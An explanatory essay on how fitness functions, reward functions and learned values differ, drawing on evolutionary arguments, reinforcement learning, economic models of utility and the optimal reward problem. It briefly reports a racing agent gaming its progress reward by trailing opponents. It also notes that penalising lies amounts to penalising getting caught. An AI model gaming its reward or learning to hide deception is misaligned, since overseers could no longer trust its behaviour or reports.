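# Fitness functions, reward functions and why agents are not given the simplest goal

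## What an agent is selected for and what it values

A selection process keeps some agents and discards others according to a measure called its fitness function. In evolution that measure is reproductive success. In machine training it is a score that a designer sets, such as the number of games a program wins. An agent can do well by this measure without caring about it. People eat because food tastes good and seek company because they like it, and hardly anyone makes everyday choices by estimating how many descendants each will bring. Biologists and philosophers study this difference between what agents are selected for and what motivates them to explain where desires come from. Engineers face it when they decide what to reward an artificial agent for.

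### Why people do not simply want descendants

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, asks in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) why evolution did not produce minds that want only inclusive fitness, if genes spread only by raising it. Inclusive fitness is biologists' measure of evolutionary success, and it counts an individual's own reproduction together with that of relatives, each weighted by relatedness (a sister counts for one half). If people wanted only inclusive fitness, they would have sex only to conceive, and would not have invented the condom. They would eat because they had worked out that the starving leave few children, and they would give up sweets once sweets did them harm. Women past menopause would look after grandchildren until they cost the family more than they contributed, and would then kill themselves.

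Yudkowsky rightly rejects the objection that an animal with no separate appetite would neglect to eat and die. An agent that wants descendants, and knows that it must eat to have them, will eat. Similarly, an agent without curiosity will explore with no definite purpose if it knows that doing so tends to help. Yudkowsky does not accept ignorance as a sufficient explanation for why animals are not built this way either, since a brain could in principle be born knowing facts about what helps reproduction. An agent that values only reproduction is a coherent design, so the explanation for its absence has to lie in how brains came about.

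Evolution alters working brains a little at a time and cannot replace one with a new design, as a programmer might. The early brains it built on could act only on short-term rewards. An early animal could notice that an apple tasted good and look for more, but it could not foresee that eating sugary food in the autumn would help it store fat, survive the winter and mate in the spring. Selection favoured brains in which events that reliably went with reproduction also felt rewarding at the time. Those rewards were already in place when human ancestors began to reason about distant consequences. Using the new reasoning to pursue sugar and sex took a far smaller change than rebuilding the whole system around a concept of inclusive fitness.

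This is a historical argument, and Yudkowsky offers no experiment to support it. It explains why the first brains ran on short-term rewards better than it explains why the arrangement lasted. Yudkowsky allows that another billion years of selection might produce true fitness maximizers, in which case human motives would be an intermediate stage and no great achievement of design. It is a separate question whether a mixture of other motives could serve fitness better than pursuing fitness directly, and answering it requires a more precise definition of reward.

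### How reinforcement learning works

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a signal of how good the result was. In the 1890s the psychologist Edward Thorndike shut cats in boxes that opened when a cat pulled a string or pressed a platform. At first the cats clawed at everything. Over repeated trials their escape times fell, in one example from 300 seconds to six or seven. Whatever a cat had done just before the door opened became more likely the next time, so the cats learned to escape without being shown how.

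The computer version has the same parts. At each moment the agent is in some situation, or state. It takes an action, the state changes, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The reward function is the rule that produces this number. The agent's policy is its way of choosing an action in each state, and learning adjusts the policy so that total reward tends to go up.

Reward often arrives long after the action that earned it, and many methods deal with the delay by learning a value function, an estimate of the reward still to come from a given state:

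$$V(s) = E[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots]$$

Here $E$ means the average over what might happen, and $\gamma$ is a number a little below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. After each step from a state $s$ to the next state $s'$, the agent computes the prediction error, $\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$, which is the difference between what it got and what it expected. It then moves its old estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the new evidence, so $V(s)$ becomes $V(s) + \alpha\delta$.

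For example, a monkey sees a fig tree, climbs it, picks a fig and eats it. Only eating the fig brings a reward, which is 1. Every estimate starts at zero, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. On the first visit, eating the fig produces an error of 1, so the value of having a fig in hand rises to 0.5, while the value of seeing the tree stays at zero. On the second visit, picking the fig brings the monkey to a state it now values, so the value of seeing the tree rises to 0.225. Eating the fig then raises the value of having it in hand to 0.75. After many visits, the value of seeing the tree settles at 0.9 and that of having the fig in hand at 1. The monkey now expects the reward, so the error occurs when the tree comes into view and no longer when the monkey eats the fig.

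Something very like this happens in real brains. Dopamine neurons in a monkey's midbrain respond to unexpected sips of juice or pieces of apple. When a tone or light regularly comes first, their response to the food shrinks and their response to the signal grows. *Using rodent data to elucidate dopaminergic mechanisms of ADHD*, a 2024 review, calls this pattern transfer. If the expected juice fails to arrive, the neurons fire less than usual, according to *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond*, a 2020 review. There is also causal evidence. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* (Schultz, 2024) describes experiments in which monkeys and rodents repeat whatever leads to artificial stimulation of these neurons. The match is imperfect, however. The philosopher Jeremy Pober notes in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (2025) that some researchers doubt that the circuits usually named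 are the ones that compute reward, though he thinks the prediction-error model holds up despite this doubt.

### Built-in and learned rewards

For the monkey, the sweetness of the fig is a primary reward, because evolution made sweetness rewarding. The sight of the tree is a secondary reward, which works only because the monkey has learned that it predicts a primary one. Singh, Lewis and colleagues draw this distinction in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010) and describe a test for it. A secondary reward fades unless the primary one keeps following it. If the tree stops bearing figs, the monkey will lose interest in the tree but still like sweetness.

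Singh and colleagues conclude that evolution made exploration a primary reward, one that is rewarding in itself. Clark Hull's influential drive theory, from the mid-twentieth century, had instead traced all behaviour to a few bodily needs, such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain, and treated every other motive as something the animal had learned to connect with them. Singh and colleagues recount that hungry rats will sometimes explore a new space before they eat, and will cross an electrified grid to get there. Monkeys press a bar for the chance to look out of a window. Children explore so soon after birth that they have had little time to learn any connection between exploring and food. The chance to explore also stays rewarding without further pairing with a primary reward, whereas a secondary, or learned, reward would lose its effect. This is strong evidence about exploration,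 but it doesn't show that everything people value was there from birth.

### Four layers

The fig-eating monkey also shows how four things that are easy to run together can differ.

| Layer | In the monkey | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness function | Surviving offspring, including those of relatives in proportion to relatedness | The selection process; the monkey never receives it as a signal |
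| Reward function | A number for each event, high for sweet fruit on an empty stomach | Genes, after selection over many generations |
| Value function | An estimate of the reward to come when this tree is in sight | The monkey's own experience |
| Values | Figs, and perhaps the company at the tree | Whatever learning has left the monkey wanting for its own sake |

The reward for eating a fruit depends on the state of the body as well as on the fruit. Rolls argues in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) that genes specify a set of primary rewards, and that the reward value of a food's taste, smell and sight changes with hunger. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes places the human reward function mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, separate from the cortex and basal ganglia, which do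 much of the learning.

Fitness, reward and value can diverge when the forest changes. If a storm strips the tree of fruit, the monkey's value function is wrong until some disappointing visits correct it, but its reward function stays the same. If a farmer plants a variety that is very sweet but has no nutrients, the monkey gets plenty of reward and no fitness. Better learning makes this worse, because the monkey spends more time at the useless tree. Eating a nourishing but bitter fruit would help the monkey survive, but nothing in its experience encourages it to do so.

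Values are the hardest layer to define. The philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Tim Schroeder hold that desiring something for its own sake means having a reward system that treats it as a reward when it arrives. Pober objects with two cases. Marge expects to hate frog legs, tries one out of politeness and loves it. Homer buys a chocolate bar that he adored as a child and finds it far too sweet. On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, Marge wanted frog legs all along and Homer did not want the chocolate, which sounds backwards. Pober instead identifies desire with the reward that the system predicts, so Homer did want the bar and Marge came to want frog legs only after tasting them. Pober grants that these intuitions don't refute the older theory, since Marge might always have wanted some broader kind of taste without knowing that frog legs had it. In terms of the table, Arpaly and Schroeder put values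 next to the reward function, and Pober puts them next to the value function.

An individual may also learn values from sources other than its own rewards. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2025) describes agents that adopt the incentives they see another individual pursue. For example, a young monkey might come to seek out a leaf because its mother does. Rigoli counts these acquired incentives as part of the reward function, using the term more broadly than in the table.

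### Two simpler goals

Two goals would be simpler than this untidy arrangement, since each would rank every outcome by a single quantity. One is fitness, the goal of Yudkowsky's imagined creature. The other is pleasure. An agent with this goal would want only its own pleasant experience and freedom from pain, and would treat figs, company and offspring as means to that end. Psychological hedonism is the claim that people already have this goal.

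A monkey that wanted only fitness would ignore the sweet, empty fruit once it understood what the fruit was, but it would need to know a great deal about how its actions lead to descendants. A monkey that wanted only pleasure could manage with much less knowledge, though it would have no reason to avoid the fruit. Reward in the technical sense is a number that changes behaviour, which is different from pleasure. An agent that learns from this number can end up wanting something else, such as figs.

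### Choosing a reward for an artificial agent

The designer of a machine takes evolution's place and can write the reward function directly. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) describes several well-known cases. The program that mastered the board game Go received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other moment, so its reward function was the measure of success. For the video game Dota 2, OpenAI's team instead rewarded a weighted mixture of events in the game. When the team rewarded only wins and losses, the agent learned about ten times more slowly and its progress levelled off for a while. Sony rewarded its racing agent for progress around the track. The agent learned to follow opponents that were fast enough, because this earned the reward without risking a crash, so the designers had to add a reward for overtaking.

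Experts must adjust hand-written reward functions many times, so researchers have also looked for ways to produce them by computer. The phrase "learned reward function" can refer to two quite different results.

A reward function can be found by search. A program tries many candidate reward functions, lets agents live and learn under each one, scores each agent's whole life with the fitness function, and keeps the candidate whose agents score highest. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) proposed this search as a model of how evolution arrives at rewards, and called the best candidate the optimal reward function. The search takes place outside the agent's life, during which the reward function stays fixed.

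The other, a learned reward model, comes from people's judgements. People compare or rate examples of behaviour, a model learns to predict their judgements, and the agent then trains on the model's scores. People are noisy and inconsistent judges, as Mathewson points out, and the model helps to smooth out their answers.

These procedures have different standards of success. A reward function survives the search only if agents that learn from it do well, however odd its rewards look to a human reader. A learned reward model passes if it reproduces people's judgements, and an agent that trains on it may still end up doing something that those people did not want. (To add to the confusion, Singh and colleagues also describe the value function as a learned reward function, because its predictions act as secondary rewards. That is a third thing, and it changes during the agent's life.)

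Byrnes writes that nobody knows the right reward function for a very capable agent. Penalizing lies seems wise and penalizing getting caught seems foolish, but the two penalties are the same, because a reward function can respond only to lies that something detects. A designer who tries to reward the goal itself faces measurement gaps like this one, and perhaps slow learning, as in Dota. A designer who rewards something easier to learn from risks rewarding the agent for things that don't serve the goal, as with the sweet tree that has no food in it. The design question is which reward function leads a particular agent, with its limits, to the highest fitness, and when that is the fitness function itself.

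## Why an agent that knows too little should not value fitness alone

Economists treat the choice between fitness and other goals as a problem of information. In their models, an agent has a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome or act, and the agent picks the act with the highest expected utility. Natural selection sets the utility function before the agent's life begins, and the agent then acts on its own beliefs. The models have no separate stage for learning what to want, so utility serves as both the reward function and the agent's values.

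If an agent understood exactly how its actions affected its chances of reproducing, the best utility function would be the number of its descendants. No other goal could lead to better choices by that measure, and most would lead to worse ones. An agent therefore benefits from wanting food or company for its own sake only because it lacks this knowledge.

### Evolution as principal, animal as agent

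The owner of a firm cannot watch the manager all day, and the manager knows more about the daily work. The owner therefore writes a contract that makes profit attractive to the manager and lets the manager make the decisions. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, with the owner as principal and the manager as agent. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, describe evolution in the same terms and credit the analogy to the economist Ken Binmore.

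Selection has acted on diets and habits over many generations, so an animal can inherit a taste that reflects far more experience than it could gather itself. But selection works too slowly to respond to where the fruit is today or whether a leopard is lying under the tree, which the animal can see. The animal therefore does better when selection shapes what it wants and the animal decides what to do.

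The models call the principal Nature and speak of Nature choosing a utility function. This is shorthand for a competition in which the animals whose utility functions lead to more descendants come to make up the population. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, point out that Nature is an unusual principal because it can set the agent's preferences directly, which no employer can do. Nature and the agent also have no conflict over information, but Nature can pass on its information only through the agent's likes and dislikes.

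### A bonus for the act itself

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, model a life as a single decision. Suppose a monkey can cross open ground to eat some fruit, or stay where it is. It survives and reproduces with probability $p$ if it goes and $q$ if it stays. The monkey gets a utility of 1 if it survives and reproduces, and 0 if it doesn't. Eating the fruit adds a utility of $y$ in either case. If $y = 0$, the monkey eats only because it believes that eating will help it reproduce, whereas if $y > 0$, it also likes eating.

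Both probabilities vary from one occasion to the next. The monkey receives a signal about each, which may be poor, and it turns both signals into estimates by the same rule. Let $\Delta = p - q$ be the true advantage of eating, and let $\delta$ be the monkey's estimate of that advantage. The monkey eats when

$$y + \delta > 0$$

whereas it would ideally eat whenever $\Delta$ is above zero. Proposition 1 of the paper gives the value of $y$ that leads to the most success:

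$$E[\Delta \mid \delta = -y] = 0$$

The left-hand side is the average true advantage of eating on those occasions when the monkey, bonus included, is exactly undecided. At the best $y$, eating and staying are equally good on average in these borderline cases. To see why, consider a slightly larger bonus. It makes no difference when the monkey was already firmly for or against eating, and it turns a few borderline refusals into meals. If those meals help on average, the larger bonus adds descendants, and if they do harm, a smaller bonus would be better. The best bonus is the one at which neither change helps. (The proof assumes that the true advantage never falls, on average, as the estimated advantage rises.)

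So $y$ should be zero only when $E[\Delta \mid \delta = 0] = 0$, meaning that a monkey that judges the two options equal is right on average. A monkey with accurate beliefs meets this condition and needs no taste for fruit. The same is true of a monkey that badly misjudges the easy cases but gets the close ones right.

One of Samuelson and Swinkels's examples shows how much a bonus can help. In it, $p$ is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and the monkey observes it exactly, as it might if it could see every danger on the way to the tree. The chance of surviving without the fruit, $q$, is always 1/3, but the monkey doesn't know this. Its guess $g$ about $q$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and is unrelated to the true value.

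The monkey is undecided when $g = p + y$. Since $g$ cannot exceed 1, this happens only when $p$ is at most $1 - y$. On the undecided occasions, then, $p$ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to $1 - y$, and its average is $(1-y)/2$. Proposition 1 requires this average to equal $q$, so

$$\frac{1-y}{2} = \frac{1}{3}, \qquad y = \frac{1}{3}.$$

To find the chance of success, start from the 1/3 that the monkey gets by always staying, and add the gain $p - 1/3$ on each occasion when it eats. For a given $p$ it eats with probability $p + y$, or with certainty if $p + y$ is above 1. For any bonus between 0 and 1 this gives

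$$\frac{1}{3} + \int_0^1 \left(p - \frac{1}{3}\right)\min(1,\, p+y)\,dp \;=\; \frac{1}{2} + \frac{y(1-y)^2}{6}.$$

With no bonus the chance is 1/2. With $y = 1/3$ it is $1/2 + 2/81$, or about 0.525. A monkey that knew $q$ would eat exactly when $p$ was above 1/3, and its chance would be $1/3 + 2/9 = 5/9$, or about 0.556.

| Monkey | When it eats | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Never eats | Never | 0.333 |
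| Always eats | Always | 0.500 |
| Values only reproduction | When $p$ is above its guess about $q$ | 0.500 |
| Also likes eating, with $y = 1/3$ | When $p + 1/3$ is above its guess about $q$ | 0.525 |
| Knows $q$ and values only reproduction | When $p$ is above 1/3 | 0.556 |

Although the monkey that values only reproduction sees $p$ perfectly, it does no better than one that eats at every opportunity. It wrongly refuses the fruit on 2/9 of all occasions and wrongly eats it on only 1/18. The bonus makes wrong meals more common, but the refusals it prevents would have reduced fitness more. Overall, it recovers four ninths of the fitness the monkey loses through ignorance.

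### Errors in close decisions

A taste for fruit should correct the errors that change the monkey's choice, even if its average error points the other way. In the example above, the two agree. The monkey's guesses about $q$ average 1/2 when the truth is 1/3, so it overrates staying put, and a bonus for eating offsets this. But suppose the true advantage of eating averages $0.1 + 0.5\delta$ when the monkey's estimate is $\delta$, and its estimates average 0.6. The true advantage then averages 0.4, so the monkey overrates eating on average. It should still get a bonus of 0.2, because eating is better on average whenever $\delta$ is above $-0.2$. At $\delta = 0$, for example, where the monkey would be undecided without a bonus, eating is better by 0.1. Its overestimates occur only where it would rightly have eaten anyway, so they don't affect its choice.

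Samuelson and Swinkels also construct a case in which the monkey is right on average about both options but still needs a correction. Here $q$ is always 1/4, and the monkey's guesses about it are spread evenly from 0 to 1/2. The monkey sees $p$ exactly, and $p$ also averages 1/4, but most of its values are low and a few are high. Since the monkey never guesses that $q$ is above 1/2, it can be undecided only when $p$ is below 1/2. This excludes the best opportunities, and the remaining values of $p$ average about 0.18, which is less than $q$. Eating is therefore the worse choice on average when the monkey is undecided, so selection should give it a slight dislike of eating.

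How strongly an animal wants something depends on how useful the thing is and how reliable the animal's own judgment of it is. Suppose the animal estimates the advantage of an act as $\delta$, and the true advantage averages $a + b\delta$. The best bonus to add to the estimate is then $a/b$. A large $a$ means that the act is usually valuable, and a small $b$ means that the estimate contains little information. As $b$ approaches zero, the bonus grows until the animal can hardly refuse. People can choose not to blink for only a few seconds, and Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is because we rarely have good reason to think that not blinking is wise.

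### Why a steak on the table is hard to refuse

An animal often relies on the same taste in decisions it knows different amounts about. A hunter deciding whether to pursue a distant herd may know a good deal about this season's dangers. When the hunter has a steak in hand, his judgment about whether to eat it may be unreliable, because years of plenty have taught him almost nothing about whether a famine is coming. Selection should therefore give his judgment more weight in the first decision than in the second, but a single fixed liking for steak can't do this.

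Samuelson and Swinkels solve the problem by adding a utility for leaving an option that the animal can see or smell. In their example, the chance of success without the steak is always 1/2, and the hunter's guess about it is again evenly spread from 0 to 1. The chance of success from eating ranges evenly from 3/8 to 3/4 if the steak is already in hand, and from 1/8 to 1 if the hunter must hunt first. Both average 9/16, but the hunt varies more, so a hunter who thinks hunting is a bad idea is more likely to be right than one who thinks the same of eating a steak in hand. The calculation used for the monkey gives a best push towards eating of 3/8 when the steak is in hand and 1/8 when it is not. Selection can produce both by giving the hunter a utility of 1/8 for eating steak and −1/4 for leaving a steak in front of it.

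This penalty describes temptation well. A hunter who sees a steak and refuses it is worse off than one who never saw it, so it may be better to stay away from the steak even when the hunter is sure of refusing it. People put the cashews back in the cupboard for the same reason. On this account, the inner conflict is part of a design that would have been useful in the environment where it evolved.

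The account holds only if animals know more about getting food than about the value of eating it, which Samuelson and Swinkels expect but do not measure. An animal with poorer information also doesn't always need a stronger push. In their counterexample, an animal needs no push in the situation it knows less about and a push against eating in the one it knows better, because the errors happen to fall on the close decisions.

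### Combining inherited and local information

Even with the best bonus, the monkey does worse than one that knows $q$. Rayo and Robson find conditions under which a utility function can close this kind of gap completely, so that the agent acts as if it had all of Nature's information as well as its own.

In the model, the agent chooses an action $x$, such as how many kilos of nuts to store for the winter. The best amount depends on the state of the world, $\sigma$. Nature has a signal $s$ about this state, which reflects generations of winters, and builds it into the agent's utility function. The agent has its own signal $t$, which reflects what it has seen this autumn. Neither sees the other's signal.

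A short proof by contradiction shows that utility cannot be offspring alone. An agent that values only offspring chooses how much to store based on $t$, since that is all it knows. Members of two populations with the same $t$ but different inherited signals $s$ would therefore store the same amount. But the best amount rises with $s$ whenever $s$ carries information about the winter, so the amount they store is right for at most one value of $s$. For the choice to respond to $s$, the utility function must include something besides offspring that depends on $s$.

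Rayo and Robson then prove that adding one term, which depends only on the action and on $s$, is enough. For every amount of nuts there is one value of $t$ at which that amount would be right. The added term adjusts the agent's preferences so that an agent with that $t$ does not want to store more or less. The theorem requires some regularity, in particular that higher signals indicate higher states and that higher states make larger actions more worthwhile.

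The formula is simple when fitness falls with the square of the distance between $x$ and $\sigma$, and both signals equal $\sigma$ plus independent, normally distributed errors:

$$U = \text{fitness} - \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}(x - s)^2$$

Here $\lambda$ is the inherited signal's share of the total precision, where a signal's precision is 1 divided by the variance of its error. The best way to combine the two signals is the weighted average $\lambda s + (1-\lambda)t$.

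Suppose the inherited signal points to 10 kilos, the agent's own observations point to 15, and $\lambda = 0.8$. An agent that valued only fitness would store 15 kilos. With the formula's utility function, the agent also dislikes moving away from 10, with a weight of $0.8/0.2 = 4$, so it chooses the $x$ that minimizes $(x-15)^2 + 4(x-10)^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $(x - 15) + 4(x - 10) = 0$, so $x = 11$. This equals $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 15$, the amount that an agent with both signals would have chosen, even though this agent doesn't know why 10 kilos feels right.

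$\lambda$ would be 0.8 if the inherited signal had an error variance of 1 and the agent's own signal had an error variance of 4. The agent that values only fitness would then have an average squared error of 4, compared with 1 for an animal that ignored its own observations and always stored the inherited amount. The agent with the mixed utility function would do better than either, with an average squared error of 0.8.

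The added term vanishes as the agent's own information becomes much better than the information it inherited. Rayo and Robson illustrate this with a hike across Baffin Island, where rivers are more dangerous overall than polar bears but hikers worry more about the bears. Hikers seldom have a good reason to walk up to a large carnivore, so inherited fear can be enough to guide them. Crossing a river is often worthwhile, and they have to judge from the current and the depth whether to do it. In a later version of the paper, Rayo and Robson (2013) make the general claim more strongly. They argue that the strength of a desire depends on how ignorant people are of a thing's significance, and they reject the common view that people want things in proportion to how much those things add to fitness.

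The model also applies to the young monkey that comes to want what its mother wants. Suppose one animal acts first, and a second animal watches and has its own signal. The first animal's action already combines the inherited signal with a local one, so the second benefits from moving its own action towards it. In the quadratic case, the best weight on the first animal's action lies between one half and one, and it increases with the precision of the inherited signal. Rayo and Robson connect this with experiments in which monkeys readily learned to fear snakes by watching a frightened monkey, but were much harder to teach to fear flowers. The experiments fit the model, but they do not show that the monkeys' inherited information is as precise as the model requires.

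### Too few births to learn from

Robson (2001) argues in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* that an animal has too few offspring in its lifetime to learn what to eat by trying different foods and seeing which lead to more offspring. In a stable population, each couple has on average two offspring that survive to replace them, and an animal cannot learn much about diet from two results. A taste for certain foods in effect replaces one individual's experience with that of many ancestors.

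In an example from Robson and Robalino, option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3. Option B reverses these probabilities. A learner tries each option once and then commits to whichever produced more, tossing a coin if they tie. A beats B with probability $2/3 \times 2/3 = 4/9$. They tie with probability 4/9, and the coin favours A half the time. The learner therefore commits to A with probability $4/9 + 2/9 = 2/3$, and makes the wrong choice a third of the time.

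An animal born with a preference for A averages 5/3 offspring. The learner averages $2/3 \times 5/3 + 1/3 \times 4/3 = 14/9$ after it commits. If these were their growth rates, the ratio of animals born preferring A to learners would almost double in ten generations. More practice improves the learner's choices slowly. After five trials of each option, which would produce about fifteen births, it would still choose the wrong option about 14 per cent of the time.

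Animals eat far more often than they give birth, so an animal that finds the right food rewarding can learn where to get it. In *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, Robson (2001) analyses this with a two-armed bandit, in which a player chooses repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts. In his version, the machines dispense food. If the utility of each amount of food equals the expected rate of births from it, a simple rule of thumb leads the animal to the better machine without any beliefs about probabilities. Robson also proves a converse, that any rule that does as well as possible whatever the payouts must behave as though it had this utility function. In this model, unlike the previous two, the animal should value food exactly as much as it adds to fitness.

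The small-sample argument is strongest against an animal that uses births as its reward signal, and weaker against one that wants offspring but can reason from other evidence. The second animal could notice that a diet made it thin and conclude that it would have fewer young, without waiting to count them. But it would need to know that thinness reduces fertility, and animals in the earlier models lack that kind of knowledge.

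Some evidence also arrives too late to use. Samuelson and Swinkels give the example of a swamp full of poisonous snakes, where one crossing in 1,000 ends in a fatal bite and the rest pass without incident. They compare it with a poisonous mushroom that kills two eaters in 1,000 and makes the rest very ill. The mushroom is deadlier per attempt, but almost every animal that eats it survives and learns to avoid it, while an animal can cross the swamp safely many times without any warning. An inherited fear of the snakes is therefore more useful than an inherited fear of the mushroom, and it should persist even when the animal thinks it has good reason to feel safe.

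The philosopher Jack Vromen doubts that any of this describes what happened. In *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, he objects that Robson offers no evidence that human ancestors faced anything like a two-armed bandit. Robson's rule of thumb is also harder to follow than it seems, because the animal must alternate between the machines and keep a running total of the difference between them until it passes a threshold. An animal without that memory might stay with a machine after a satisfying result and switch after a poor one, and it could go on switching forever. Vromen concludes that Robson has explained why intelligence benefits a creature that already has utilities, but not how the utilities arose.

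He also calls the competition unfair. Robson compares flexible animals that have utility functions with automata whose every choice is genetically fixed, and gives no reason to think that such automata ever existed or competed with our ancestors. In Robson's picture, genes fix what animals like but don't influence how they learn, although real animals learn some things much more readily than others, as in the example of monkeys and snakes. These are good objections to the bandit model as history. They weaken the arithmetic about births less, because it doesn't depend on the bandit model and holds for any animal that must judge its options by a handful of offspring.

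### Whether utility still follows fitness

In *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?*, Korb and Brumley (2015) argue against the view that if desires compensate for ignorance, they need have no connection with what is good for an animal. They attribute this view to the economists. They accept that utilities fill the gaps in an animal's predictions, but argue that the gaps may follow a pattern. If animals systematically underestimate the value of good acts and the harm of bad ones, filling the gaps will make good acts attractive and bad acts unattractive, as common sense expects.

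They support this with a simulation in which agents on a grid choose between two acts, reproduce with some probability, and pass on slightly altered utilities. The correlation between an agent's utility for an act and its number of offspring was about −0.0125 in one set-up, zero in another and 0.012 in a third. The two nonzero correlations are statistically significant but tiny. The positive one is also hard to interpret, because the agents in that set-up underestimated both acts' chances of success by 0.01. They therefore judged the difference between the acts correctly, so there was no error for a utility to correct.

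A second set of runs fits Yudkowsky's account of how brains came about. Among agents that at first underestimated the better-liked act, its average utility reached 0.84 when utilities began to evolve before predictions, and 0.40 when predictions came first. Some of this difference may be due to time, since utilities had 150 more steps to evolve in the first case. A larger problem is that Korb and Brumley kept the true chances constant throughout each run. Selection could then make the better act attractive enough with any large enough bonus, so the simulation leaves out the close decisions that the original result depends on.

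Samuelson and Swinkels do not hold the view that these critics attack. In the formula $a/b$, an act that is usually valuable has a large $a$ and so tends to get a large bonus, but Samuelson and Swinkels deny that the bonus measures the act's value. Rayo and Robson's later version is closer to the view under attack, but it also replaces one explanation of a desire's strength with another and does not claim that desires are random.

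Schulz (2014), in *Niche construction, adaptive preferences, and the differences between fitness and utility*, criticises a different idea, that fitness and utility are more or less the same quantity. Biologists can compare the fitness of two animals, or of one animal before and after a change, because fitness always concerns expected offspring. Prairie dogs that dig tunnels to escape extreme temperatures, for example, have improved their fitness. But when a person who cannot get a job decides not to want it, economists have no general way to tell whether that person's utility has gone up, because the old and new utility functions may have different scales. Schulz adds that selection proceeds by small steps and can stop at a local optimum, whereas economists usually assume that an agent finds the best option available.

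Most of this criticism doesn't apply to the models, because in them Nature ranks utility functions by the number of descendants they lead to, not by the agent's own utility total. In the fruit example, a monkey with a bonus of 1 always eats and averages a utility of 1.5. A monkey with a bonus of 1/3 averages only about 0.78 but leaves more descendants. Samuelson and Swinkels also deal with the local peaks, but only by assuming a condition on the monkey's estimates that gives success a single peak, which small changes in taste can reach.

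### Could the agent simply know?

All these arguments assume that selection can give an animal a taste more easily than it can give it the facts behind the taste. Samuelson and Swinkels defend this assumption with the example of carrots. If some animals like carrots a little more than others, selection will favour whichever strength of liking works best, however complicated the route from carrots to healthy young. To know the reasons from birth, an animal would have to evolve a brain that represented vitamin A, its effects on the body and how those effects change reproduction. That would take many more coordinated changes, and the knowledge might be useless until most of them were in place. The animal can't work out the facts for itself either, because the link between one nutrient and healthy births is too weak to detect in a lifetime.

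This is a reasonable argument that knowledge is hard to inherit, but it doesn't show that inheriting it is impossible. Samuelson and Swinkels note that people seem to be born with some knowledge of grammar. They reply that a basic grammar would fit in a couple of dozen pages, while a summary of what is known about nutrition would take thousands. They also admit that no real animal uses one rule to interpret every signal, as their monkey does. Their argument requires that animals have fewer rules than there are kinds of situation. In the fruit example the best bonus is $1 - 2q$, which is zero only when $q$ is 1/2. An animal that meets many situations with different values of $q$ will need a bonus in nearly all of them. A better rule for interpreting signals could remove the need in one situation but not in the others.

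Rayo and Robson are more cautious about why evolution took this route. They describe two other arrangements that would work equally well in their model. An animal born with Nature's information could value offspring alone. An automaton could have a utility function that rewarded the single correct act in every possible circumstance, so it would not need to think. They regard both as unrealistic for human beings. Human ancestors did not know, for example, that the compatibility of two parents' immune systems matters to their children, though people seem to prefer the smell of compatible partners. But because built-in desires already produce the best choices in the model, there would have been no selection pressure to replace them, and Rayo and Robson allow that evolution may have arrived at this arrangement by historical accident.

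The conclusion weakens gradually as the agent knows more. If the agent storing nuts had much better information of its own, so that $\lambda$ was 0.1, the weight on the inherited amount would fall from 4 to about 0.11, and the agent would store 14.5 kilos instead of 11. It would then lose very little by valuing fitness alone.

An intelligent agent might also treat its own tastes as evidence. Samuelson and Swinkels recommend this to people. A pregnant woman who craves a food has some reason to think it is good for her, even if she cannot say why. But an agent that learns from its tastes and still acts on them counts the same information twice. Suppose the nut-storing agent realises that its fondness for 10 kilos reflects its ancestors' experience, and revises its estimate of the best amount from 15 to 11. Its fondness still has a weight of 4, so it now stores 10.2 kilos instead of 11, which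 is too little. Samuelson and Swinkels avoid the problem by assuming that the agent does not use its utilities to form its beliefs, because they think our ancestors rarely reasoned in this way. The assumption is less likely to hold for modern people, or for a language model that has read about its own training.

Desires that evolved to make up for missing knowledge remain even if the agent later gains that knowledge. Suppose the climate changes so that the right amount to store becomes 15 kilos, and the agent learns this with certainty. Its utility function still penalises moving away from 10, so it stores 11, a squared error of 16. An agent that valued only fitness would store 15 and make no error. Rayo and Robson see something similar in the demographic transition, the fall in birth rates that accompanied rising incomes in modern times. People with contraception and more money than their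 ancestors have used both to live better, and have had fewer children.

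## Searching for the reward function that best serves a fitness function

The economists can find the best utility function with algebra because the agents in their models make only one or two decisions. An agent that learns over thousands of steps is too complicated for that, so finding its best reward function requires a search that tests candidates in simulated lives. Singh, Lewis and Barto proposed such a search in 2009, and Singh and colleagues developed the method further in 2010. Researchers now call the task of finding the best candidate the optimal reward problem.

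### Two searches, one inside the other

To state the problem, a designer has to fix four things: an agent $A$ with a particular way of learning, a set $R$ of candidate reward functions, a range of environments with a probability distribution $P$ over them, and a fitness function $F$ that scores a whole life. The optimal reward function is then

$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in R}\; E_{M \sim P}\; E_{h \sim \langle A(r),\, M\rangle}\,\big[F(h)\big]$$

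Here $M$ is an environment drawn from $P$, and $h$ is the history of what the agent observes and does there while it learns from the reward function $r$. The best reward function is the candidate with the highest fitness $F(h)$, averaged over many lives and environments.

The outer search compares reward functions, and the inner search is the agent's learning during a single life. What the agent learns is lost when its life ends. Only the reward function carries over to the next agent, which starts with no experience in another randomly chosen environment. Singh and colleagues expected the outer search to capture facts that hold in every environment, such as that ripe fruit is nourishing, and the inner search to capture local facts, such as where the fruit trees are.

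The set $R$ always includes a reward function that rewards the agent for exactly what $F$ measures. The best reward function in $R$ therefore leads to at least as much fitness on average as this one.

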